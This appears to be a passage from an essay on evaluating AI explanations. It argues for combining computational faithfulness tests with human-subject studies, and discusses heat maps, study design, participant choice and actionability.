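The objection rules out replacing tests on the model with tests on users, but it doesn't count against doing both. Jacovi and Goldberg also call it important to evaluate how useful explanations are for some purposes. The two kinds of test measure different things, so a developer can act on the combined results.

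| | People decide better with the explanation | People don't decide better |
|---|---|---|
| **It passes tests on the model** | Use it | Change the display, the training or the task |
| **It fails tests on the model** | Use it only as a warning signal, and don't present it as the model's reasons | Drop it |

The fake heat map belongs in the lower left cell. On average, deleting "delivery" and "Tuesday" would change the output no more than deleting other content words, so an erasure test should show that the map is fake without involving users. The faithful map of Don's review belongs in the upper right cell if the manager ignores the full stop. In that case, an HCI researcher might replace the map with a list of reviews that lack a full stop and need a second look.

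Some tests on people provide evidence about faithfulness. For example, researchers could ask a user of the fake map to predict what the model will do after someone deletes "Tuesday", and she would do badly. This differs from testing whether she can find the right answer to the customer's complaint. Jacovi and Goldberg warn about that second kind of success. Even good predictions may not be enough to establish faithfulness, as the misleading rules for the bail model showed.

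Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking fidelity before running user studies, so that nurses don't spend time on an explanation that misrepresents the model. But the order can't be quite so strict, because testers don't know which claim to test until they have talked to users about what the explanation means. Chatbot users, for example, disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant, and the same number could be correct under one interpretation and false under another.

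This is the best reason to develop explanations with HCI researchers rather than hand them a finished method to test. A team could ask users what they take a display to mean, choose a method whose scores can support that meaning, check the scores against the model, and only then measure how the display affects users' decisions. For example, if users think a darkly shaded word is one whose removal would change the answer, the team should show deletion scores rather than gradients.

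### Slow studies and fast models

Suh and colleagues compare an untested explanation to a drug sold without clinical trials. However, a company may replace an AI model before a trial is over, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. Ehsan and Riedl concede that working with a community such as radiologists takes a lot of time and money, needs support at several levels of an organisation, and can delay publication.

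Some findings still apply when the model changes, though. People will probably overrate long words in a heat map whichever model it explains. Whether people can improve on a model's decisions depends much more on the model, particularly on how often it is wrong and in which cases. It therefore makes sense to repeat the computational tests for every new version, and the decision studies when the display or the pattern of errors changes.

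Automatic scores that researchers have checked against human judgments could fill the gaps, but they can go out of date too. Schuff found moderate positive correlations between joint-F1 and people's ratings among the earlier entries in the HotpotQA ranking, but among later entries the correlations were weaker, and some were negative. Developers may have learned to raise the score without making explanations better for readers. The study included only ten real systems, so each period had very few, and the trend could be due to chance.

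Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that producing new methods quickly does more good than slow work on foundations. Deep learning did advance that way, with theory trailing behind. They reply that accuracy gave deep learning a clear measure of progress, and explanation research has no equivalent. Without one, producing methods faster would mostly give practitioners more to choose from. The roughly 24 people in their survey who used feature attribution already reported 16 different techniques.

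### Ten doctors or a thousand strangers

Many human tests use the people who are easiest to recruit. Suh and colleagues found that many papers relied on college students, even for tools meant for pilots or doctors, while others had only two or three specialists. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists user studies ranging from nine air traffic controllers to 1,324 members of the public.

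Testing a few experts and testing many crowdworkers both have drawbacks. In the Dagstuhl seminar's plan for a study on tumour images, each expert looks at 20 images, and the model is wrong on only three because more mistakes could destroy the experts' trust. If ten doctors took part and caught 15 of the 30 mistakes, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way, even if we treat all 30 answers as independent. Such a study could distinguish a very good explanation from a useless one, but it would miss a modest improvement. A study with a thousand crowdworkers would give a precise result, but only for people who don't read scans.

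The right participants for a study depend on what it tests. Crowdworkers can stand in for doctors in a test of whether a longer word looks more important, since both groups see colours in much the same way, but not in a test of whether a doctor will notice that a highlighted spot is harmless. For the hiring classifier, the seminar proposed asking members of the public to play the applicants, which is reasonable because almost anyone may apply for a job. It considered hiring managers much harder to imitate.

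Specialists aren't always good judges of explanations either. Suh and colleagues cite work in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about how well they understood methods they had helped design. So even when a doctor says an explanation is clear, researchers still need to test what the doctor understood.

### Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

Some researchers want to shift attention from understanding to action. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call research on explaining models actionable if its findings lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside that research, such as a safer model or a better diagnosis. Researchers should say who is supposed to act and how, and then show that the action works. A radiologist, for example, needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically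 relevant features, which a list of important pixels doesn't show.

As an example of research that meets this standard, Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 project that extracted new chess concepts from an AI system's internal calculations and taught them to human players. Chess suits such tests because researchers can check whether players find better moves afterwards. Requiring that people act differently also implies comparing them with people who don't get the explanation. But a difference in behaviour isn't enough, because a persuasive defence of a wrong answer can also change decisions.

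Herrewijnen and colleagues apply the idea to self-explanations, but describe actionability as "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it". Requiring faithfulness rules out the fake heat map, which would do very well if better decisions were the only standard. They propose testing whether non-experts can spot errors and tell when to override the system, and whether explanations improve decision-makers' accuracy, confidence, speed and workload compared with no explanation. These are HCI experiments, so judging explanations by action is a reason to work with HCI researchers, not an alternative to doing so.

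The example of the rejected loan applicant shows how the two kinds of test would fit together. Suppose the notice gives a high card balance as the main reason. The lender can test this without human participants by running the model again with a lower balance and everything else unchanged, to see whether the decision changes. But the lender also has to find out what applicants do after reading the notice. Some may close the card instead of paying it down, which could hurt their chances if the model also counts the length of their credit history. A notice could therefore pass the first test and still lead many readers to do something that doesn't help them get a loan.
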